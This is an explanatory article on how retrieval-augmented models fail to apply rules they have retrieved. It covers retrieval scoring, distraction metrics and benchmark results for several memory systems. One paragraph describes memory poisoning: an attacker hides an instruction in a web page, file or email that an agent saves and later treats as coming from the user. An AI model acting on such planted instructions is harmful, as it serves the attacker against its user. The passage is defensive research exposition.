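# Context distraction in retrieval-augmented generation: when retrieved material displaces the rule it was meant to deliver

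## How a retrieved rule can be present and still not be applied

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model information that it did not learn in training. Before the model responds to a request, a search program searches a store of text, picks the items that seem most related to the request and adds them to the model's input. Companies use RAG so that a model can answer from internal documents. Builders of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools and over many sessions, use it as a memory of earlier work. The context is everything the model receives for one response, including standing instructions, the request, the retrieved items and the history. The reader is the model that receives the retrieved items and produces the answer or the work.

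Context distraction occurs when the search finds the item a request needs, but other retrieved material shapes the output instead. This matters most when the item is a rule, because the output can be complete, run correctly and still break a rule that was in the context.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, built a synthetic case in which a rule is retrieved but not applied. Marcus, a backend engineer, has held ten conversations with an assistant. In the third, he dictates the timeline of an outage and adds in passing that "every public-facing endpoint is supposed to have rate-limiting middleware". (An endpoint is an address at which a server accepts requests; rate limiting caps how many requests a client can send in a given time.) The other nine conversations are about unrelated work. Marcus then asks for a new forgotten-password endpoint that takes an email address,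 generates a reset token and sends an email, but he does not mention rate limits. The assistant's memory returns ten blocks of history, one of which contains the remark. The reader writes an endpoint that does everything he asked for but has no rate limit, and advises him to consider adding one in the last bullet of its closing notes.

### How the remark reached the reader

BRIDGE, the memory system in this example, processed the remark broadly as most RAG systems would, starting before anyone made a request. These systems split their text into chunks because a whole history is too long and too mixed to search as one item. BRIDGE ends a chunk at a natural break, such as the end of a conversation, or when the chunk reaches 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A language model then condenses the chunk into a note, which BRIDGE stores alongside the original text. In Marcus's case,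 the rule became one phrase in a note about an incident timeline.

A separate model converts each note into an embedding, a vector of 3,072 numbers in BRIDGE. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The model also converts each incoming request, and the system scores each note by the cosine of the angle between the request's vector q and the note's vector b, (q · b) / (‖q‖ ‖b‖). The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle widens. This embedding similarity reflects a text's overall subject, which a passing remark in a conversation does little to change.

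Embeddings also lose some of the exact wording, so many systems run a keyword search as well. BM25, a standard formula for this, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the request. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also lowers the scores of long chunks, because they are more likely to contain a given word by chance. Marcus's remark and his request share the word "endpoint", but the term that matters, "rate-limiting", occurs only in the remark and so adds nothing to the score.

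Cosine similarities and BM25 scores are on different scales, so systems often merge the two rankings instead of the raw scores. BRIDGE takes up to sixty chunks from each list and applies reciprocal rank fusion, as does a baseline in *ColaBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents. A chunk's merged score is 1/(60 + its rank by similarity) + 1/(60 + its rank by keywords). A chunk that ranks first by similarity and thirtieth by keywords scores 1/61 + 1/90, or about 0.0275. A chunk that ranks eighth on both lists scores 2/68, or about 0.0294, and places higher. The method favours chunks that match fairly well on both similarity and keywords.

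The system takes the top k chunks from the merged ranking (BRIDGE uses k = 10) and assembles the context. The three chunks with the highest embedding similarity to the request go in as original text and the other seven as notes, all in date order, with the request below them. The reader model then generates the response in a single call, under a standing instruction to apply remembered rules even when the request does not cue them.

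The chunk with Marcus's rule appeared only as a note, so at least three other conversations must have scored closer to his request. None of them was relevant to it, but the assembly step gave those three the most space.

### Why finding one item brings in others

A search program ranks documents by how closely they resemble the request, which is only a proxy for whether the request needs them. The gold item, the stored item that holds the answer or rule the request needs, may rank first or ninth, and the ranking doesn't show which item it is. A system could in theory pass every ranked document to the language model, but according to *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), developers pass only the top k and choose k by how well the system performs. The usual measure of the search step is recall at k, the share of requests for which the gold item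 is among the k items retrieved. Recall at k never falls as k grows, so a developer who watches only that number has an incentive to raise k.

If a request needs one item and the system retrieves k, up to k − 1 of the items in the context are there only because the search could not exclude them. With k = 10, that is up to nine items. An unneeded item that can influence the response is a distractor, and a distractor that closely resembles the gold item or the request in topic or wording is a hard distractor. The imbalance is even larger when measured in characters. Marcus's rule, in his own words, is about 90 characters long, and BRIDGE passed its reader about 15,000 characters of context per scenario in these tests.

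*MEME* (2026), a benchmark for memories that change over time, includes a task that requires an agent to combine a stored rule with a later change of circumstances. At k = 5, the search had missed the change in 32 of 57 failures. In the other 25, the rule and the change were both in the context, but the model still did not combine them. A larger k can retrieve the missing change in some of the 32 cases, but it risks causing more failures of the second kind.

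### The definition and why ordinary tests miss the failure

A response is a case of context distraction when it meets three conditions:

1. The search retrieved the rule, and the rule reached the reader's context.
2. The output does what the request asked.
3. The output breaks the rule because competing material in the context shaped it.

Recall at 10 is perfect for Marcus's request, but it measures only whether the gold item is in the context, not whether the reader applies it. The search could hardly have missed here, since it had ten places to fill from ten short conversations, but recall has the same limitation in a history of any size.

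Tests of finished work are usually based on the request, so they measure task success, which is whether the output does what was requested, regardless of whether it follows the rule. For example, Marcus's endpoint would pass an automated test that submits an email address and checks for a reset message. Rule compliance, which is whether the output follows the rule that applied, needs a separate check, and whoever writes it has to know about the rule.

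Agents can have nearly the same task scores but differ widely in how often they violate users' preferences. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents new tasks to which simulated users' earlier corrections applied, and scored task performance and compliance with the corrections separately. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark called ClawArena, five set-ups (one without memory, four with different ways of keeping the corrections) had task scores between 76.7 and 78.5, but the share of preferences they violated ranged from 39.2% to 100%.

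A developer can directly observe that the rule was in the context and the output broke it, but this doesn't show why. Context distraction is one possible cause of this outcome, "retrieved but not applied". Such failures look common. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy in agents with memory, 61–62% of all errors across three memory systems came after the search had retrieved the relevant memory.

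In Marcus's case, the rule was clearly retrieved but not applied. It is much less certain that this was context distraction. Nothing that Liu and colleagues quote from the answer draws on the dashboard or the hiring rubric. The model might have written the same standard endpoint with no memory at all, and even the closing advice about rate limiting might come from general training. Context distraction would be easier to diagnose if one of the nine other blocks had contained code for an older internal endpoint without a rate limit, and the new endpoint had copied its structure. The copied structure would be evidence that this block, a hard distractor, had influenced the answer.

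### Failures that look similar

*A rule that was never retrieved* gives the user the same result, an endpoint without a limit, but the reader could not have applied it. *Keep It InMind* (2026) traces many such misses to memory stores returning whatever resembles the query. Even an agent that searches its store for anything about the user that could make lilies dangerous gets nothing useful back, because the relevant fact, that the user keeps a cat, does not resemble the query. A rule can also be lost between search and reader, when a system retrieves many documents and condenses them before it assembles the context. *Seven Failure Points* lists this as a separate fault, but it also fails the condition that the rule reached the context.

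*When a retrieved item is false*, the reader may use it correctly, and the fault then lies in the material. Tests of RAG commonly separate this problem from distraction. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), for instance, scores misleading context separately from "distraction context", in which the added information is irrelevant but not incorrect. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026) reviews benchmarks that sort retrieved passages into relevant, irrelevant and counterfactual ones, and notes that they find the counterfactual ones the most damaging. All ten blocks in Marcus's context were accurate. An outdated rule is a related case, since it was once true but was not retired from the store.

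An attacker can plant an instruction by hiding it in a web page, file or email. An agent can then save it to memory during ordinary work, and a later search can return it as though it came from the user. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, locates this fault in the writing step, when untrusted text becomes trusted memory, and looks to checks on each record's origin as the remedy. The survey treats distraction as a separate fault that occurs when a system retrieves records and acts on them. Context distraction needs no attacker, and a check on origin would have passed all of Marcus's conversations because he took part in every one.

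An inconspicuous rule is the hardest case to tell apart from distraction, because in both cases the rule is in the context and the reader completes the task but breaks the rule. The difference is whether the reader would have applied the rule without the other retrieved material. If so, that material caused the failure. If the reader would have missed the rule anyway, for instance because it was half a sentence in an incident timeline, the cause was how the rule was presented.

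The available evidence does not settle which of the two is at work in cases like Marcus's, and some of it counts against distraction. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to presentation. In a harder version of their test, they added conversations on topics close to the rule, which should have reduced compliance if competition were the main cause. BRIDGE applied the rule in 43.8% of those cases, compared with 38.9% in the original test. Each figure comes from at most eighteen scenarios and has very wide error margins, so we can say only that no clear drop appeared. Zhou and colleagues found that, across six models, agents complied with 55.0% of applicable preferences when the context held a full set of 29 written rules and 54.0% when it held only the relevant ones. Removing the surplus rules therefore did not help. Those rules were short, though, and long blocks of history that resemble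 the task may well have a different effect.

Some of the failures in that experiment fit neither explanation. Some agents repeated the rule in their plans but did not apply it in the finished work, so the rule can hardly have been too inconspicuous for them to notice. Others recognised the preference but treated it as secondary to the immediate task.

There is also evidence that surrounding text makes an inconspicuous item harder for a model to use. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi et al., 2025) varied the length of the gold passage in long-context question answering and found that accuracy dropped sharply when the passage was short. The gold passages appeared among a large amount of irrelevant text, and a short passage would probably not have been hard to use on its own. Inconspicuousness and distraction may therefore often describe the same imbalance between an item and the text around it,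 and only a rerun without the competing items can begin to separate them.

### Where the term comes from

Since work by Shi and colleagues in 2023, researchers have fairly consistently used "distraction" to mean that irrelevant context makes a correct response less likely. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) quantifies this as the change in a response's log-probability when a given sentence is added to the context. Distraction in the older sense occurs when the response is correct and the change is negative. Context distraction, as defined above, extends this idea to cases where the model breaks a rule rather than giving a wrong answer.

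Many engineers know the phrase "context distraction" from Breunig (2025), *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, where it describes a context so long that the model over-focuses on it and neglects what it learned in training. His example was a Pokémon-playing agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to repeat actions from its own history instead of forming new plans once its context had grown well past 100,000 tokens. Here, the phrase means that one part of the context outweighs another, which does not require a long context. BRIDGE's contexts in these tests averaged under 4,000 tokens.

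Two of Breunig's other labels come closer. "Context confusion" occurs when the model uses superfluous content to produce a poor response, and "context clash" occurs when new information conflicts with information already in the context. In *How to Fix Your Context*, Willison grouped all of these, together with Breunig's "context poisoning" (an error that enters the context and keeps coming back), as patterns of "context rot". Willison (2025) credits that phrase, only days older than Breunig's post, to a Hacker News commenter. The commenter used it to mean the decline in output quality as a context grows and fills with distractors and dead ends.

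## Measuring distraction in question answering

Researchers usually compare runs with and without competing material in question answering, where the right answer is a name, a date or a short phrase that a program can check.

### The fixed-gold test

The tester starts with a question and a passage that contains the answer, called the gold passage. In the first run, the reader gets only the question, the instructions and the gold passage. In the second, it gets the same input plus one or more distractors. The search step cannot cause a difference between the runs, because the gold passage is in the context both times. The tester then counts the answers that changed from right to wrong.

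Answers that change from wrong to right should also be counted. If added text makes ten right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, the number of correct answers drops by only two, although eighteen answers changed. Many reader models also generate text partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured this by giving Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 147 pairs of identical prompts. The two answers were worded differently in about 12% of pairs, but only one pair had one correct answer and one incorrect answer.

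Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, ran the fixed-gold test on 10,000 questions people had entered into Google. The gold passages came from Wikipedia, and the distractors were a search program's highest-ranked passages that did not contain the answer. The prompt began with an instruction to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained one, followed by the distractors, the gold passage and the question.

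With only the gold passage, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered 56.4% of the questions correctly. Adding one distractor retrieved by ADORE cut that to 40.7%, and adding four cut it to 36.3%. ADORE is a search model trained on passages that look relevant but are not, and Cuconasu and colleagues used it to test whether such a model would cause less distraction than Contriever, their standard one. ADORE's distractors reduced accuracy more than Contriever's, which left it at 42.8% with one distractor and 38.0% with four.

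The first distractor caused most of the loss in accuracy. Going from four Contriever passages to eighteen made almost no difference (37.8%) when the gold passage was next to the question. When the gold passage came first, with the distractors between it and the question, accuracy fell to 27.5% with four distractors and 23.5% with eighteen. A fixed-gold test therefore has to keep the gold passage in the same position or average over several positions. With one distractor next to the gold passage, the other three models in the study lost two to seven points, compared with fourteen for Llama 2.

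Part of Llama 2's drop in accuracy came from adding any text at all. A single random Wikipedia passage lowered its accuracy from 56.4% to 48.6%, more than half of the drop that a related passage caused. Larger numbers of random passages had the opposite effect, and with fourteen the model scored 58.6%, slightly better than with the gold passage alone. Comparing one added passage with none can therefore overstate how much the passage's content matters. A fairer comparison swaps one passage for another and keeps the number of passages the same.

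Without the first run, which gives the reader only the gold passage, an ordinary error can be mistaken for distraction. For the question "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", the gold passage states that Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian. The reader answered "Han Solo" when two related passages were added, but it had given the same wrong answer with the gold passage alone.

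### Scoring one passage at a time

A drop in accuracy shows that a set of distractors did harm, but not which of them did it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a score for a single irrelevant passage p, given a question q and a particular reader:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The researchers first remove any passage that contains or implies the correct answer. They then give the reader the question and one remaining passage, with instructions to answer only from the documents and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. NO-RESPONSE is therefore always the right reply. The distracting effect is 1 − P, where P is the probability that the reader starts to reply NO-RESPONSE. It is 0 when the reader is certain to abstain and 1 when it is certain to answer anyway.

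Amiraz and colleagues calculate the distracting effect from the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the reader does not need to generate any text. A language model assigns a number to every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a reader could start its reply in only three ways, with the numbers 2 for the abstention token, 1 for "1987" and 0 for "The". The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of abstaining is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67, so the distracting effect is 1 − 0.67, or about 0.33.

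One of the study's examples has scores close to these values. For the question "When was the first airbag put in a car?", the accepted answer is the 1970s. A passage about airbags in a 1987 Porsche scored 0.34 with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.00 with Qwen-2.5-7B. A passage about airbag patents from the 1950s scored 0.02 and 0.00, respectively. Qwen-2.5-7B answered "1987" when given the gold passage with the Porsche passage, but gave the right decade when given the gold passage with the patent passage.

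The researchers also scored how distracting irrelevant passages were when ordinary searches returned them for questions from four public datasets. The higher a search ranked an irrelevant passage, the more distracting it was on average. When the researchers added a reranker, a slower model that compares the question with each passage directly and reorders the results, the irrelevant passages near the top were even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues argue that whatever causes a search to rank these passages highly by mistake can also mislead the model that reads them. A better search may therefore return more relevant passages while the irrelevant ones it still returns are more harmful.

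Search does not always find a strong distractor, which is a problem for anyone building a test from a small store. The team therefore also had a language model write distracting passages, to train readers as well as test them. Among the written passages, those that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer (such as "may have been") were the most distracting on average, and those that only covered a related topic were the least. For about 48% of the questions, some other method produced a more distracting passage than search with a reranker.

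So far, the reader had seen each irrelevant passage on its own, but context distraction happens when the gold item is also present. The researchers therefore placed passages that scored below 0.2 or above 0.8 next to the gold passage and averaged the results over both orders. The table gives each reader's percentage of correct answers with the gold passage alone and the percentage points it lost with a second passage.

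| Reader | Correct with the gold passage alone | Points lost with a passage scoring above 0.8 | Points lost with a passage scoring below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 5.9 | 1.0 |

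Each reader lost between about 6 and 11.5 points with the high-scoring passages, and between 0.5 and 5.4 with the low-scoring ones. The score therefore predicts harm when the answer is available. Larger size helped only a little, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost almost as much as the 8-billion one.

The score is less dependable for a single passage. One passage about medieval love poetry scored 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 with Llama-3.3-70B. Passages that distracted one reader did tend to distract the others, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage. Still, a developer checking a store for harmful items should compute the score with the reader the system will use.

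The score also depends on whether the reader follows the instruction to abstain. Falcon-3-3B often failed to abstain and answered whatever the passage contained, which made most passages look highly distracting. Other readers may sometimes answer from what they learned in training. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score to rank passages for the same question, not as an absolute measure.

### When the old answer is still in the store

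An agent that keeps memories for months will store facts that later change. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested what happens when a search returns both the old version and the new one. They used part of MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark for agent memory. The memory is a numbered list of 455 statements, and when two conflict, the higher-numbered one counts as correct. The newer facts are often invented. For example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaces him with Thomas Kyd. For 74 of the 100 questions, the list contains an outdated statement.

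In the first experiment, BM25 ranked the statements for each question, and the system added them to the context until the context reached a limit of 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The newest statement was in the context for every question at every limit, so recall was perfect. The reader, Qwen2.5-7B, still gave fewer correct answers as the limit rose.

| Token limit | Average number of statements | Correct, all 100 questions | Correct, 74 with an outdated statement | Correct, 26 without one |
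|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.2 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 | 8.6 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 | 17.0 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 | 33.6 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

Between the smallest limit and the largest, 14 answers went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. If the limit made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times (McNemar's test, which ignores questions whose result stayed the same). All the questions draw on the same list, however, so the result may not hold for other memories.

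The outdated statements were already in the context at the 64-token limit, where the reader answered only about a quarter of the affected questions correctly. The extra statements included at larger limits made this difficulty worse. Four of the 14 lost answers were "UNKNOWN" rather than outdated facts. Accuracy did not keep falling as the context grew, since the reader scored 37% when it received the entire list in a prompt of about 7,000 tokens.

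The second experiment isolated the effect of the outdated statement. For each of the 74 questions that had one, the researchers built two contexts of four statements. The first contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones that shared no content words with the question. The second swapped one of the unrelated statements for the outdated one. Both used the same prompt, which explained that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly without the outdated statement and 33 (44.6%) with it. Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model, went from 74 correct answers to 65 (87.8%). In all 50 cases where a model's answer became wrong, the scoring program classed it as the outdated value.

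This comparison avoids the problem with adding a passage where there was none, because both contexts have the same number of statements and almost exactly the same length. Poikarayil and colleagues also repeated the first experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on a list of 2,310 statements. Accuracy was 69% at 64 tokens and 58% at 512. Eighteen answers changed from right to wrong, all to the outdated value, and seven changed from wrong to right.

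It is less clear why the outdated statements had so much influence. Most of them are true in the real world, so the reader had probably learned many of them in training. In one case, the older statement gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and the newer one gives Oderzo. Prior knowledge cannot explain the errors by itself, since the reader had the same knowledge in both contexts and made no errors when the outdated statement was missing. But it may have made the reader more likely to choose the outdated statement when it was present. A company policy that changed from one arbitrary number to another might therefore cause fewer errors. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest testing this with unfamiliar names or with the order of the facts reversed, but they have not done so. Their results also come from two models in one family, and they developed the prompt on the same 74 questions.

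### Several instructions at once

In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored how well reader models follow several instructions when the retrieved documents are imperfect. They took 491 questions from operational logs in China, in areas such as law, medicine, finance and energy, and attached an average of about eight instructions to each. Some instructions assign a role or set a format. Others cover how to handle evidence, such as citing sources, reporting missing information or pointing out contradictions.

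The researchers built 983 test cases from these questions. In 447 cases the retrieved documents include irrelevant material on similar topics, in 227 they lack the answer, and in 309 they contradict each other.

On the cases with irrelevant material, the best of 13 models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, followed 83.8% of the individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 26.8% of its responses. A model that follows each of eight instructions with a probability of 0.838, independently of the others, would follow all eight about 24% of the time (0.838⁸), which is close to the observed rate. The scores of GPT-4.1 (80.0% and 19.5%) fit the same calculation fairly well. Miao and colleagues, however, call the gap a collapse and attribute it to the difficulty of combining instructions.

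The low score for whole responses is therefore weak evidence that the instructions interfere with each other. It does show that a model must follow each rule very reliably when many apply. To follow all eight instructions in 90% of responses, it would need to follow each one about 98.7% of the time.

The models had more trouble when the evidence was missing or contradictory. When the documents lacked the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score but declined to answer in only 42.7% of cases, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6%. When the documents contradicted each other, DeepSeek-R1 pointed this out most often, in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 least often, in 18.5%. All 13 models recognised contradictions significantly more often when given an explicit instruction about handling evidence, which most of these cases lacked. The instructions were not assigned at random, so other differences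 between the cases may account for some of the improvement.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did better on some measures but not all. Miao and colleagues' two most useful comparisons are between models from the same developer. Qwen3-235B-Thinking followed every instruction in 26.8% of the cases with irrelevant material, compared with 20.8% for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. It also declined unanswerable questions 18.1 percentage points more often. DeepSeek-R1 recognised contradictions 14.4 points more often than DeepSeek-V3.1 but was no better at following every instruction when the documents included irrelevant material (21.9% against 22.1%).

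Small score differences between models on this benchmark mean little, because a language model graded the instructions that a simple program could not check. In a sample of 50 responses, it agreed with human experts 86% of the time on whether a response followed every instruction. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

A larger problem is that *EnterpriseRAG* has no equivalent of the first run in a fixed-gold test. Every case has imperfect documents, so there is no score for the same questions and instructions with clean ones. A model that exceeds a word limit when it receives twenty documents, most of them irrelevant, might also exceed it with two useful ones. The results therefore cannot show how many instructions models broke because of the documents.

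### How the prompt can change the result

Instructions about when to abstain can affect a distraction score more than the distractors do. Fasolino asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about well-known subjects under several conditions, with 147 runs of each. With no documents and an instruction to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% correctly. In two other conditions, the prompt included passages and told the model to answer only from the context, and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. With passages returned by a search, the model answered 77.6% correctly. With three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs and so scored 0%.

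The model did what the prompt asked, but accuracy alone would suggest that irrelevant passages had destroyed its ability to answer. The distracting-effect score would instead suggest no distraction, since a reader that always abstains scores near 0. Fasolino's experiment used one compressed model and 37 different questions, so other readers may not follow the instruction as strictly, and Falcon-3-3B often did not.

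The prompt can also distort results when the gold item is present. Before settling on their final prompt, Poikarayil and colleagues used one that encouraged the reader to reply "UNKNOWN". With only the newest statement in the context, Qwen2.5-7B gave that reply to 46 of the 74 questions. Adding three unrelated statements raised correct answers from 28 to 39, which could look like evidence that irrelevant text helps. Under the final prompt, the same reader answered all 74 questions correctly with three unrelated statements present. The outdated statement did harm under both prompts, but abstentions made up more than half of the errors under the earlier one.

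In their 2024 experiments, Cuconasu and colleagues allowed the reader to reply "NO-RES" and counted every reply without a correct answer as wrong. The drop in accuracy from 56.4% to 40.7% may therefore include abstentions as well as wrong answers, and only the wrong answers could be evidence that a distractor misled the reader.

A tester can avoid much of this confusion by keeping the instructions identical across runs and counting abstentions separately from wrong answers. Checking whether a wrong answer repeats something from the distractor also helps, because repetition is the best evidence that the distractor shaped the answer. These categories can overlap. When Fasolino put false names and numbers into retrieved passages, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted falsehood were also noncommittal.

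### Rules that the request never mentions

In question answering, the question specifies what the reader has to find. A question about the capital of Australia needs the name of a city, and the newest and outdated statements each contain one. The reader has to choose between them, and its answer shows which one it chose. Marcus's request for a password endpoint, however, doesn't call for a decision about rate limits, so the reader can complete the endpoint without making one, even if no other item in the context concerns rate limits.

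Results from question answering could overstate or understate how much distraction affects the use of rules. Most of the strong distractors in these tests contain a plausible wrong answer, while the material that competes with a rule often contains no alternative to it, so the results could overstate the effect. They could also understate it, because a question directs the reader to the gold passage, while a request that never mentions a rule does not direct the reader to that rule.

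The measures are also hard to apply to rules. The distracting effect is a valid measure only if the model should abstain when the context lacks the necessary information. If Marcus's memory contained no rule about rate limits, the model should still write the endpoint, so the probability of abstaining would not measure distraction. Accuracy is not enough either, because task success and rule compliance need separate scores.

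*EnterpriseRAG* scores individual instructions, but all of them are in the prompt, and the retrieved documents supply only evidence. The model does not have to find a rule among the documents, recognise it as a rule or work out that it applies. Even so, the best model failed to follow about one in six instructions when the documents included irrelevant material. Models would probably miss more if the instructions were passing remarks in old conversations, but the benchmark has no such cases.

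## Testing whether a retrieved rule governs new work

To check for the failure in Marcus's case, a tester has to plant a rule in the material the system searches, ask for ordinary work without mentioning the rule, and grade the work. Liu and colleagues built such a test, and Marcus's password endpoint is one of its scenarios.

### Why a question about the rule tests something else

In most benchmarks for agent memory, the system answers a question about the history and is scored on its answer. For Marcus's history, the question might be "What rate-limiting setup does the team use?" Unlike his real request, this question contains the word "rate-limiting", so a keyword search would easily find the remark, and the reader would only have to repeat it.

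A memory system can answer questions well and still fail to apply what it has stored. On LongMemEval-S, a standard benchmark of questions about long chat histories, BRIDGE answered 84.6% correctly, 1.4 points below the best previously reported result. In the planted-rule test, it applied a required rule in 35% of scenarios. The two tests use different histories and reader models, so the gap between the scores does not measure the difference between recalling a rule and applying it. But a developer who ran only the question-answering benchmark would not have seen the failure to apply rules.

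### How to build a planted-rule test

Each scenario needs a history that contains one rule and a request that the rule applies to. Liu and colleagues built theirs in five steps:

1. Write a specification with a user, a rule, the conversation in which the rule comes up, and a request. The request must fall under the rule without naming its subject.
2. Have a language model write ten dated conversations from the specification. The first introduces the user and the project. The third contains the rule as an aside in a discussion of something else, and the other eight are about unrelated work.
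3. Check whether any other conversation gives the rule away and whether the request hints at it.
4. Feed the conversations to the memory system in order, send the request and save the response.
5. Grade the response against the rule.

The check in step 3 is necessary even when the instructions for writing the conversations are strict. GPT-4.1-mini examined the 180 conversations that should not have contained a required rule and flagged two that stated or implied it. It also flagged one of the 20 requests because it named the rule's subject.

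A test of a rule that bans something needs a request whose obvious solution breaks the ban. In one scenario, an engineer mentions that his team has banned eval(), a Python function that runs text as code, after an attacker used it to run code on the company's servers. He later asks for a function that calculates expressions users type in, such as "2*sin(x)+3". Passing the text to eval() is the quickest solution, so a response that avoids it is some evidence that the ban had an effect.

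If the reader avoids calling eval() on text from users, that does not prove it is following the retrieved rule, because avoiding this is also standard security advice. A tester can measure how often the reader would comply anyway by sending each request without any memory. All five set-ups that Liu and colleagues compared had access to the history, so some of their passes may not have depended on memory.

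The grader marks each rule "applied", "violated" or "not applicable". The pass rate is the number of "applied" verdicts divided by the total number of "applied" and "violated" verdicts. Each rule scenario gets one verdict, so in a set of 20 a single response changes the pass rate by five percentage points.

What counts as "applied" depends on the rule. In one scenario, the assistant must mention payment-card security whenever it writes code that handles card numbers, so a reminder is enough. Marcus's rule requires working middleware, and the grader rejected the response that wrote the endpoint but only suggested rate limiting in its closing notes. A tester should write down what counts as compliance with each rule before reading any responses.

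The grader ignored the rest of the work, so an endpoint with a rate limit would pass even if it never sent the email.

### How four memory systems performed

Liu and colleagues ran the same scenarios with BRIDGE and three other memory systems. Mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract short, separate facts from each conversation, and LangMem labels each fact with a type, such as "preference" or "project constraint". Graphiti stores facts as a graph of linked entities and records the period during which each fact was valid.

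The reader was always an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1-mini, instructed to apply remembered rules unprompted. For reference, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort read the whole history with no search step. OpenAI made both models and the one that wrote the scenarios. The researchers chose Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader because language models tend to favour output from their own family.

Besides required rules and bans, the researchers tested two kinds of patterns that a user demonstrates but never states. These were coding conventions, such as a fixed format for error messages, and procedures, such as following the same five steps in four past incidents. A fifth test extended each required-rule scenario to five requests, the last four written by a simulated user. The table shows the pass rates, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

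| Test | BRIDGE | LangMem | Graphiti | Mem0 | GPT-5 with the full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required rule | 35% (15–55) | 80% (60–95) | 70% (50–90) | 40% (20–60) | 90% (75–100) |
| Banned approach | 55% (35–75) | 90% (75–100) | 65% (45–85) | 75% (55–90) | 95% (85–100) |
| Coding conventions | 81% (72–89) | 47% (31–62) | 76% (65–86) | 46% (31–62) | 95% (88–100) |
| Procedure | 88% (77–96) | 55% (43–66) | 49% (35–62) | 50% (39–60) | 84% (73–94) |
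| Required rule, five requests | 40% (20–60) | 75% (55–90) | 70% (50–90) | 55% (35–75) | 95% (85–100) |

With BRIDGE, the reader applied a required rule in 7 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 of 20 with LangMem. LangMem's advantage could come from making the rule more conspicuous or from surrounding it with less competing text. In Marcus's scenario, LangMem stored the rate-limit rule as a separate item labelled as a project constraint, and the reader added the middleware and cited the constraint. Such an item is much harder to overlook than half a sentence in an incident timeline. But LangMem also passed the reader less text, about 5,700 characters per scenario compared with BRIDGE's 15,200.

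A short context was not enough by itself to make the reader apply the rules. Mem0's contexts averaged 2,300 characters, yet the reader applied only 40% of the required rules. Mem0 may have discarded some rules when it extracted facts, but the researchers audited only BRIDGE's retrieval, so it is unclear how often Mem0's reader had the rule at all.

GPT-5 applied 18 of 20 required rules even with all ten conversations, about 27,500 characters, in its context. The scenarios are therefore solvable, but GPT-4.1-mini might not do as well with the same text, because GPT-5 is a stronger model and was prompted to identify the applicable rules before writing and to check its response afterwards.

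BRIDGE did much better than LangMem on patterns. Liu and colleagues attribute this to what each system stores. When a user follows a convention without stating it, LangMem has no sentence to extract, while BRIDGE's notes describe the work as a whole. A developer who replaces conversation notes with a list of extracted rules may therefore get a system that follows stated rules better but misses habits the user only demonstrated.

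A developer also can't easily send each request to the system that suits it. Language models given only the request correctly classified it as needing a stated rule or a demonstrated pattern 49–61% of the time. Always answering "rule" would have been correct 60% of the time.

Readers also dropped rules they had applied earlier in the same conversation. In the five-request test, the grader counted 15 cases in which GPT-5 applied a rule and then dropped it by the last reply. The count was 11 for LangMem and 6 for BRIDGE, whose reader had applied fewer rules to begin with. GPT-5 still has a pass rate of 95% because the grader gives one verdict for all five replies together. A test of long conversations needs a verdict on each reply to catch these cases.

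### Other graders, readers and runs

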